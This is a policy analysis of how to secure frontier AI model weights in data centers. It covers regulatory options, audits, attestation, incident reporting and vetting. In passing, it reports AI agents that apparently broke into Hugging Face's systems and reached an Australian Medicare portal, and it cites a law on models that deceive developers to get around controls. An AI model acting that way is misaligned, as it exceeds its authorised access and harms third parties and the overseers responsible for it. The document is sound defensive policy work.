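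At first the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic protection for electronic records. The Pentagon had also let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some contractors lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment.

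An outside check can still miss serious problems. Companies that handle payment cards have to scan their networks for known flaws, but independent researchers found that some approved scanners didn't reliably detect them. As a result, some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. A regulator for AI data centers could guard against this by testing the assessors, for example by putting a few known faults into a rack of servers and seeing which assessors find them.

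Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so a small group of inspectors could get to know each one well, which is an advantage over healthcare. But one developer may use many buildings, some rented and some abroad, so the regulator would need enough inspectors to cover the sites as well as the companies. Too few assessors would cause delays. When FedRAMP took too long to approve cloud services, some federal agencies used unapproved ones.

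### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these lessons to sketch four approaches, which differ mainly in who has to take part and what happens if they don't. Their ratings, slightly reworded here, are judgements rather than measurements.

| Option | Who it covers | Expected security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of a high-risk model | High | High | High |
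| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Developers that choose to work with the government | Low | Low | Very low |

Government-enforced standards would need a new law. In RAND's example, an institute within the Commerce Department sorts developers by the number of calculations used to train their models. Developers above 10^26 must have a plan to withstand state attackers and accept regular audits and tests by government hackers. Those between 10^23 and 10^26 must meet a basic set of controls and pass a yearly audit. Those below 10^23 must register their models, apply the basic controls and certify themselves. The basic controls correspond roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale and the stricter goals to SL3 and SL4, so even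 the strongest of the four options does not reach SL5.

The thresholds would need frequent revision. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, as they did until 2023, then two years after a model is trained with 10^26 calculations, a developer could match it with an eighth as many. The new model would be just as attractive to a thief but would fall into the middle tier, where developers don't have to plan for state attackers.

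Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. The White House could set it up more quickly by changing the government's purchasing rules, without going through Congress, but a later administration could reverse it just as quickly. Industry certification would need a consortium with enough money and independence to discipline its own members. Voluntary collaboration has no common requirements to enforce, though the government could help companies with standards and testing.

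RAND says the choice among the four options depends on how dangerous policymakers think stolen or misused models could become, and whether they trust the market to protect the models. Only the government-enforced regime seems to have enough authority to address theft by states. Its high rating assumes that the regulator has enough staff and keeps its rules up to date, which the health and chemical regimes failed to do.

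### One failed test under each option

RAND's options all target developers, so they would affect a separate data center operator mainly through its contracts. The invented example below shows how much difference that makes.

A developer that rents its data center has promised that copying out its 500-gigabyte model would take at least 365 days. At that rate, testers should be able to get out only about 1.4 gigabytes in 24 hours. They get out 40 gigabytes through the management network, which the data center's operator runs. At that speed, a thief could take the whole model in twelve and a half days.

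Under the government-enforced regime, the developer would have to agree on a correction plan with the regulator. RAND suggests 30 days to fix critical failures, with monthly progress meetings. If the developer doesn't finish on time and the regulator treats the delay as a critical violation, the fine could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. A developer that is 30 days late would owe $160 million. RAND also suggests capping total fines at a share of yearly revenue, perhaps 2 percent, which is $400 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The regulator could also stop the developer from training or releasing its most advanced models until it fixes the problem.

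The developer would pay that fine, although only the operator can repair the network. The developer would therefore need a contract that lets it require a quick repair and recover the fine if the operator is late. A law could address this more directly by giving the operator its own duties, as the European Union's NIS2 directive does for companies that sell data center services.

Under authorisation for federal use, the result would depend on whether the rules cover that building. RAND's version is meant to cover the developer's own security, but officials would still have to decide whether that includes a site used only for training. If it does, the government could suspend or withdraw the developer's authorisation. That threat is serious for a company with large federal contracts but weak for one that earns nearly all its revenue from other customers. Agencies that depend on the model might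 also press for leniency.

An industry consortium could demand a correction plan, suspend the developer's certificate and publish the failure. If competitors sit on the committee that decides, they might go easy on one another. The developer could also leave the consortium. Mitch and colleagues conclude from the electricity and payment card industries that enforcement by industry ends up depending on powers granted by the government. This is clearly true of electricity but fits payment cards less well, because a merchant that can no longer accept cards loses sales immediately, whatever the government does. Chip makers and cloud companies could in principle apply similar pressure by refusing to supply uncertified developers, but they would be turning away some of their largest customers.

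Under voluntary collaboration, the developer might learn of the problem from government testers it had invited. It could fix the network the same week, without waiting for anyone to approve a plan. It could also put off the repair for months to avoid interrupting an important training run, and its customers might never find out.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. These duties start on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 calculations.

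The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders, so an auditor has to consider at least some aspects of data center security. The audits measure companies against their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, so how far the auditor goes depends largely on what the developer has written.

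In the example of the failed test, if the developer had committed to a 365-day minimum in its framework, the auditor would have to report the open management network as a material departure. If the developer had committed only to "restrict outgoing data", the same building might pass. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The Act doesn't require the framework to cover the power supply or the cooling plant.

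In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the blueprint's outside audits and its conditions for government purchases depend on earlier steps that it does not state. For data centers, an obvious earlier step would be to agree on a security standard.

The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The Act doesn't explicitly give the auditor a right to enter a building the developer doesn't own, so a developer that rents its machines should secure that right in the contract. Auditors must also show that they have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models. The Act doesn't require similar expertise in firmware, electrical systems or physical security, and a team chosen for its knowledge of model behaviour could easily overlook a badly configured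 control processor.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text. State officials can ask for the report, but their copy may be redacted too. The pages about data center security are likely to be the most heavily redacted, although officials would need them to judge whether the weights are safe.

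The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The Act requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign agency had copied its model if no one was hurt.

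Illinois sensibly addresses the staffing problem seen in health records by having developers pay the costs of administering its law, so the responsible agency depends less on the state's general budget. If the federal government later adopts equivalent rules with independent audits, Illinois can let developers follow those instead.

No developer has yet had to undergo an audit under the Act. The first deadline is 1 January 2027, when large developers must file a statement that identifies their owners, offices and contacts but does not cover the strength of their security.

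### California's bills and the White House accord

In 2025, California legislators proposed regulating AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. Both bills dealt with AI systems in general, and neither would have guaranteed an inspection of the data centers where those systems run. Under SB 813, whether certification covered data center security would have depended largely on the standards each certifier chose.

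SB 813's legal protection would have been a stronger reward than a favourable audit report. It could also have been risky if certifiers competed for business by making their tests easier. AB 1405's register of auditors could help a developer find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one.

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. Its text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agreed to:

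- put controls in place that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give an internal team the job of making sure those controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord's controls concern risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and they should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. The accord doesn't mention firmware, physical access or the theft of weights, so an auditor could follow it closely without checking whether a spy could get into the data center. Some of the work would also help protect against theft, because isolating a network makes it harder for a model to get out and for a thief to send out weights. Amazon and Microsoft, which run data centers that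 other developers rent, are not among the signatories.

The companies also decide much of how the audits will work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves". The accord does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

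### Evidence between audits

A yearly audit may miss a problem that lasts only a few weeks. Attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it is running, could give the auditor evidence from the rest of the year.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 servers and someone has installed unapproved firmware on 20 of them. An inspector who checks 100 servers at random has about an 18 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If every server sends a signed report of its firmware version each day, the auditor's software can compare all 10,000 reports with a list of approved versions. The 20 should show up within a day, as long as the attacker hasn't compromised the hardware that produces the reports.

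An operator could keep sending a report that a server produced before someone changed its firmware. To prevent this, the auditor sends each server a new random number, and the chip includes it in the signed report. An old report will have the wrong number.

Attestation covers the state of the machines, while logs can show what people did with them, such as who approved a transfer of weights. The main danger is that someone will alter the log afterwards. The system can put a digital fingerprint of each entry into the next one, so that a change to an old entry no longer matches the fingerprints that follow. The operator also sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every hour. If an administrator later deletes an entry and rebuilds the log, the result won't match the auditor's fingerprint. An administrator could still falsify entries from the past hour, so the interval should be shorter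 for the most sensitive systems.

These records would help a regulator with few inspectors decide where to inspect. According to Mitch and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already requires nuclear companies to report performance indicators and security events, and it concentrates inspections on companies with repeated or serious problems.

Signed reports from servers don't prove that a data center is secure. A server missing from the operator's inventory won't send any, so auditors need to count the machines and compare the total with purchase records. Even a valid report doesn't rule out a flaw in the approved software or a probe attached inside the server.

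Logs have similar limits. They can show that two accounts approved an operation, but not whether one person had both passwords or an approver had accepted a bribe. They don't record traffic over a cable that nobody monitors. A log may also show that an engineer dismissed an alarm within a minute, but an auditor still has to find out whether the engineer had a good reason.

Attestation would therefore let auditors spend less time checking software versions and more time inspecting the data center in person. They could trace cables, interview night-shift technicians and try to extract model weights through the management network. The scanner failures in the payment card industry are a good reason to continue these inspections even when every automated report looks normal.

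### Objections to compulsory audits

Small companies have good reason to fear the cost of compliance. Mitch and colleagues report that start-ups with fewer than 50 employees find the rules for defence contractors and classified work hard to meet, partly because they often have no dedicated security team. Some give up defence work as a result. If AI rules had the same effect, they could protect the largest developers from competition.

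Illinois avoids most of that problem by exempting developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less, and RAND's example lets developers of the least powerful models certify themselves. These exemptions don't fully protect small suppliers, because a large developer may pass its obligations on by contract to a small data center operator or maintenance firm, and the law won't limit how much paperwork the developer demands. The government already gives small defence contractors free advice and training, and could do the same here. Exempting a company because it is small makes less sense if its model is as capable as those of the largest developers, because a thief could get an equally capable model from a weaker target.

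Auditors may also be reluctant to criticise the companies that pay them. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. The danger is greater in a field with few experts and few clients, where losing one developer could cost an auditor much of its income.

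The people best qualified to design audits of AI companies and systems may also be the ones selling them. The leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for such audits seventh in importance among the field's priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendation. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, and the recommendation may well be right.

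A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor itself and paying it with fees collected from all developers. It could also limit how many years in a row one firm may audit the same company, though frequent changes would be expensive while so few firms can do the work. Signed machine reports would also help, since the regulator could repeat the auditor's comparison and see whether the auditor had ignored a problem. Government hackers could carry out some of the tests at the most important sites. They don't need the developer's business, though they may want to stay on good terms with a company that supplies their agency.

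The objection about secrecy is harder to answer, because a report listing every weak point in a data center would help anyone who wants to break in. A firm that audits several developers would hold several such reports and become an attractive target itself. Illinois allows developers to keep the material on their own premises and stop auditors from copying it or taking notes. This reduces the risk of a leak but makes the auditor's work harder to check later.

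Developers could reveal less by publishing only the results of agreed tests, not how the testers got in. For example, a customer could learn that testers moved 40 gigabytes out of a building with a limit of 1.4 gigabytes, and that a second test after the repair stayed within the limit. The regulator would need the full report, including the testers' route through the management network, because another developer might be renting space from the same operator and be exposed to the same weakness.

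## Sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and vetting

If testers find a way to copy model weights out through one operator's management network, every other developer that rents from that operator needs a warning. The same is true after a real break-in, when there is often less time to act. A developer can't warn companies it doesn't know are exposed, and it may not know who attacked it. Governments can help with both problems. They can also check employees and test defences in ways that companies can't.

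### What each side knows

Governments have intelligence on foreign agencies, records that no employer can search, and testers who have studied how those agencies work. Companies are usually the first to see an attack on their own machines. They also know how a training cluster is built, so they can tell an intelligence analyst whether a stolen password gives access to an office calendar or to stored checkpoints.

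Mitch and colleagues sort useful information into three kinds. The table adapts their examples to show who would be likely to supply each one.

| Kind of information | From a government | From a company |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, for decisions about budgets and buildings | Whether a foreign state is targeting AI developers, and how hard | Plans that change its exposure, such as a new data center abroad |
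| Operational, about a particular campaign | A hacking group's profile and usual methods | Weaknesses found in its own security tests |
| Tactical, for use within hours or days | Network addresses linked to an attack | Signs of a break-in, or of criminals misusing its models |

One industry expert told the RAND researchers that the government sends companies too much tactical data, which they can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to do. This is a serious complaint for data centers, because an executive deciding whether to pay for a shielded building could use an assessment of which states want the model, but not a list of suspicious network addresses.

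### How a warning could travel

Suppose an operator finds unapproved firmware on a few servers that it rents to a developer. If the exchange works well, it might go like this:

1. **Detection.** The operator rules out an ordinary mistake and tells the developer. Both preserve their logs.
2. **Report.** They send a federal agency the times, the equipment affected and what they have seen. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, updated its reporting form in November 2026 to use a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). This makes it easier to connect incidents that look unrelated.
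3. **Protection of the reporter.** The agency removes the companies' names before it passes the report on. Legal rules limit how others can use the report against them.
4. **Analysis.** Government analysts compare the report with others and with classified intelligence. They may recognise a campaign that neither company could have identified.
5. **Declassified warning.** An intelligence agency writes a "tearline", a version of the finding that leaves out how the agency knows. Companies can read it without a security clearance.
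6. **Change to controls.** Other operators check their own servers, correct what they find and report the results.

In an example from Mitch and colleagues, an intelligence agency learns of a phishing campaign against AI developers' employees. It gives a tearline to one lead federal agency, which passes it to the developers' security teams. The teams look for signs of the campaign and reply even if they find nothing. The lead agency combines the replies, removes the names and returns the results to the intelligence agencies. It then sends more detail to the developers that found something.

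Replies that report finding nothing are useful too. If nine developers find nothing and one finds several compromised accounts, analysts have reason to ask what that company has that the attackers want.

### Where the exchange stalls

Security clearances are an obstacle to sharing threat intelligence. An employee with a clearance may read the full intelligence, but only in a secure room, and can't repeat it to most of the engineers who would have to change the controls. A tearline, a version written for release at a lower classification, can reach all of them but may be too vague to act on. Mitch and colleagues recommend streamlining both clearances and the release of tearlines. They note that Google already handles classified data, while newer developers may not have the facilities to do so.

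The number of federal contact points also confuses companies, according to RAND's interviewees. RAND's report proposes one lead agency for AI developers and considers NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CISA and the NSA for the role. The NSA probably has the most relevant intelligence, but a company may hesitate to give its logs to a spy agency.

Lawyers may advise a company to say as little as possible, because a report of a break-in could become evidence in a customer's lawsuit. Competitors that meet to discuss their defences may also worry about antitrust law. Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in September 2025, and to make clear that its legal protections apply to AI developers. *AI Security Priorities* proposes protecting reports made in good faith and strictly separating security discussions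 from commercial ones.

Fear of publicity is harder to deal with because publicity also does some good. IAPS argues that reporting could push companies to improve their security to protect their reputations. But a company that expects bad headlines has a reason to interpret its duty to report as narrowly as possible. One compromise would be to keep the first report confidential and publish an account after the companies have fixed the problem.

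RAND also suggests an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI, if developers want one. ISACs are membership organisations through which companies in an industry exchange warnings. The AI version could begin as a group within the existing ISAC for information technology, with a second organisation for chip makers and service providers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC in July 2025. A year later, *AI Security Priorities* still said the field needed to build a dedicated body. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already lets some leading developers share information, but *AI Security Priorities* finds gaps in its membership and in the amount of security work it does.

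A new organisation won't necessarily help. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of companies that use threat intelligence, in which only 17 percent called ISACs and similar groups their main source, and at most 18 percent named a government programme. More information can also overwhelm a small security team. RAND therefore recommends that developers first tell the government what they need. The collected reports would need as much protection as auditors' reports.

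The government continues to create new channels. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) reports that CISA recently set up an alliance, ANCHOR-CI, to share information with critical infrastructure companies, and that officials announced plans in February for an AI security collaboration framework. Unless one of these becomes the main contact for AI developers, they may add to the confusion that RAND's interviewees described.

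### Who must report an incident

Voluntary sharing lets the company with the most to lose from bad news decide whether to report it. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) to require incident reporting in critical infrastructure, but the requirement takes effect only after CISA issues a final rule. CISA published the proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), in April 2024. It missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule and a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

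CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, after missing another target in September. MeriTalk reported that it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027, so the table below uses the proposed rule. The other rules are all in force except New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Time to report | Stolen weights | Near miss | Breach at an operator |
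|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Probably, as a substantial loss of confidentiality | No | Yes, if the operator is large enough; perhaps the developer too |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Only if the theft leads to death or injury | Generally no | Only if it leads to an incident the developer must report |
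| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same as California | Generally no | Much the same as California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Five days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, under the code | Generally no | If it seriously compromises the model, through the developer |
| EU NIS2 Directive | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | Possibly, if the theft causes considerable damage | Voluntary | Yes, if the breach is significant |

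Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law requires a developer to report a theft that injures nobody. The European code treats the loss of weights as serious even if nobody is injured. CIRCIA would probably do the same in the United States, but its final text could still change.

None of these rules generally requires a company to report an attack that failed. Suppose an egress limit keeps a thief from copying more than 3 percent of a model before the operator notices. The developer may regard this as a success, but another developer with a looser limit would want to know about it. For this reason, IAPS recommends sharing near misses as well as completed breaches. NIS2 comes closest to requiring such reports, because it covers some incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't. It also lets companies report others voluntarily. SB 53 makes a narrow exception by requiring a report when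 a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

The two state laws apply to developers, so if an intruder entered a rented building's management network, the operator might not have to report it to California. The developer might not hear about it either, unless its contract requires the operator to notify it.

CIRCIA would reach far beyond AI. One security executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine estimated that it would apply to about 316,000 organisations. Most would be covered because they work in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and exceed the federal size limit for a small business. A large data center operator would presumably be covered as part of the information technology sector, though IAPS wants the government to ensure that it is. A small developer with a very capable model might not be covered.

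The law gives CISA the power to issue subpoenas, and the proposal would make companies keep records of an incident for two years. These measures help only if the agency suspects an incident, so a company that stays silent about a theft nobody else has noticed will be hard to catch.

Governments can also use contracts to require reporting. IAPS suggests requiring suppliers to report incidents, and ExecutiveGov says a federal contracting rule on threat and incident reporting was due in September 2026. A contract could also require a developer to report near misses, but only if the developer wants the government's business.

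### Three incidents and who heard about them

Three incidents involving OpenAI show how differently information can move.

| Incident | What happened when |
|---|---|
| Breach of OpenAI | **Early 2023:** an outsider gets into internal discussions. **April 2023:** executives tell staff; the board also learns of it. **July 2024:** the public finds out from The New York Times. |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | **11–13 July 2026:** agents attack the company. **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack. **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible. **26 August:** OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports. |
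| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | **June 2026:** the access takes place. **10 September:** OpenAI reports it to the Australian government. |

OpenAI never told the authorities about the 2023 breach. The New York Times reported that the intruder took details from employees' discussions but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. SB 53 would not require a report of a similar breach today if nobody were hurt. CIRCIA might require one if the company fell under the rule and the loss of confidentiality were substantial.

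The Hugging Face case was different because the victim disclosed the incident first. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI discovered it four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face could see the effects on its systems, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done. A trusted channel between developers and the companies they might affect could bring that evidence together sooner.

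CIRCIA might not have required the most useful report, which was the one from the developer whose agents carried out the attack. The law applies to a company that experiences an incident. Hugging Face clearly did, but it is much less clear whether a developer also "experiences" an incident when its agents break into someone else's system. The detailed reports appeared about six weeks after the attack, which is reasonable for a careful investigation but slow for a warning to other developers that run similar tests.

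In the Medicare case, at least 72 days passed between the access and the report. Those dates don't show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the access or slow to report it. If the company knew in June, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have helped. If it learned of the access only in September, it needed better monitoring, because CIRCIA's deadline starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened.

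The case also crossed a border, so a report to CISA would have reached Australia only if American officials had passed it on. Developers whose agents can reach systems in other countries need to know in advance which foreign authority to contact.

### Government vetting

Companies can interview employees and call their references, but they can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that vetting staff well enough for SL5 may require classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers for companies.

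*AI Security Priorities* cites recent cases in which North Korean operatives used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies. It also cites the case of a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. A normal check of criminal records and past employers could miss people like these.

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help:

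- **A full clearance.** The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates the person and then keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism records. Only US citizens qualify.
- **A tailored investigation.** Officials look for particular dangers, such as ties to a foreign intelligence service, and give the company their findings. This could include foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
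- **A database check.** The company submits a name and gets a pass or a fail. Chemical plants once had to check people against a terrorism watchlist, which identified at least ten with suspected links to terrorism.

The database check may suit a data center's large and changing workforce best. Port workers already go through a similar process. The check could cover both cooling technicians and model researchers without a months-long investigation of each. A few people with direct access to the weights could then receive the deeper investigation.

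A full clearance is intrusive. According to *AI Security Priorities*, investigators examine a person's finances, foreign travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may require a polygraph test. Mitch and colleagues want clear limits on how companies and agencies use and store this information. Employers also have to follow state laws, such as California's ban on asking about criminal history on an initial job application.

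Database checks can flag innocent people because of old or incomplete records. Suppose a company screens 5,000 employees, five of whom work for a foreign agency, using a check that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The check would flag four spies and about 50 innocent people. Because spies are rare, even a check with a low error rate can flag more innocent people than spies. A company should investigate further before it dismisses anyone, and employees need a way to challenge a mistake.

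The burden of vetting would fall heavily on foreign-born researchers, on whom the field relies. A citizenship rule would exclude many of them from sensitive work, and even a tailored investigation might treat family abroad as a security risk. RAND warns that such restrictions could slow AI development. It also mentions the existing backlog of clearance investigations, which AI companies would add to. Vetting also doesn't identify employees who are loyal but careless, or who later start selling secrets because of debts that the checks missed.

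### Government testers

Some government "red teams", groups that attack a system with permission to test its defences, can use classified intelligence to imitate particular foreign agencies. They may also have more time, which would help them imitate a patient intruder. Mitch and colleagues describe a CISA team that spent eight months testing one federal agency, whereas commercial tests seem to last two or three months on average.

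The government already offers such tests free to defence contractors and critical infrastructure companies, and RAND wants to extend them to AI developers. With the developer's consent, testers could also publish common weaknesses without naming anyone. NSA and CISA did something similar in 2023, when they used tests of many large organisations to list common mistakes in setting up networks.

Developers may still refuse because they worry that officials will see trade secrets, interrupt work or use their findings to justify more regulation. RAND suggests starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the government testers work openly alongside the company's defenders. This is a less realistic test of whether the defenders would notice an attack, but it lets them learn during the exercise. A developer that rents its machines would also need the operator's permission.

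There may not be enough testers to run an eight-month test for each major developer. RAND reports staff shortages in military red teams and a reduction in CISA's red-team personnel in early 2025.

### Public money and closer ties

*AI Security Priorities* estimates that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. It estimates that SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. The agenda was published in July 2026, so that means 2031 or later. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so one of the two is probably wrong about how fast companies and governments can move.

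Mitch and colleagues want public support for testing confidential computing on very large clusters, building larger tamper-resistant devices for weights, and trialling egress limits in real facilities. IAPS proposes that the Pentagon create two programme manager posts at DARPA, its advanced research agency, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. IAPS also suggests small-business grants and prizes. This research is a good use of public money because several developers could use the results, while a single company would have to pay the whole cost.

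*AI Security Priorities* suggests that developers could use secure sites run by the Department of Energy and its national laboratories. The government could share construction costs, offer tax incentives or promise to buy services from companies that reach a verified security level. Some existing partnerships between government and industry run for more than twenty years, and an agreement of that length would suit buildings better than a policy that changes with each administration.

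Such arrangements would tie a few companies closely to the state. A developer that depends on the government for its building, clearances and intelligence may find it hard to refuse a request that has little to do with security. Officials may become reluctant to punish a company in which they have invested. Smaller competitors could lose out, and foreign customers might wonder who else has access to their data.

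The agenda proposes clear rules on who decides what, with independent audits "potentially through a joint government-industry board". Such a board would not be very independent, because government and industry are the two partners. Outside auditors who report to Congress as well as to the partners would be a better check.

### How experts ranked these measures

The agenda's recommendations come from a ranking exercise by Irregular and RAND. Researchers invited 30 experts to initial interviews, and five took part. The interviews helped produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then attended a workshop, where they added ideas and scored each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

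The researchers converted importance scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. They also searched for existing work on each project and calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government intelligence for AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
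| Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| An organisation for sharing information | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommendations for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |
| Government background checks | 24.20 | 0.48 |

Experts ranked government intelligence second in importance out of 68 projects, just behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which scored 46.89. Public-private partnerships came sixth. Recommendations for reporting incidents scored much better on cost-effectiveness than intelligence sharing because they had a lower combined figure for effort and existing work. That figure, calculated by dividing importance by cost-effectiveness, is about 55 for incident reporting and 334 for intelligence sharing. Better reporting protocols therefore look like a sensible place to start, even though the experts thought intelligence would matter more.

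The exact positions mean little. If all 14 people scored a project, one of them changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by 6.4 points. Two such changes would add 12.9, more than the gap between first and tenth place. However, the experts agreed more closely about intelligence sharing than about the deterrence strategy, so intelligence sharing's high position is somewhat more secure than you would expect from the small difference in scores.

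The researchers recruited participants largely through their professional networks, and half of those at the workshop worked in industry, which would receive the intelligence and some of the money. Irregular also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses that partnerships, standards, red-team specifications and audits could bring the company business, and that two of the paper's authors own shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's conflict of interest seems less troubling for intelligence sharing, which it doesn't sell, than for partnerships that might pay for its tests.
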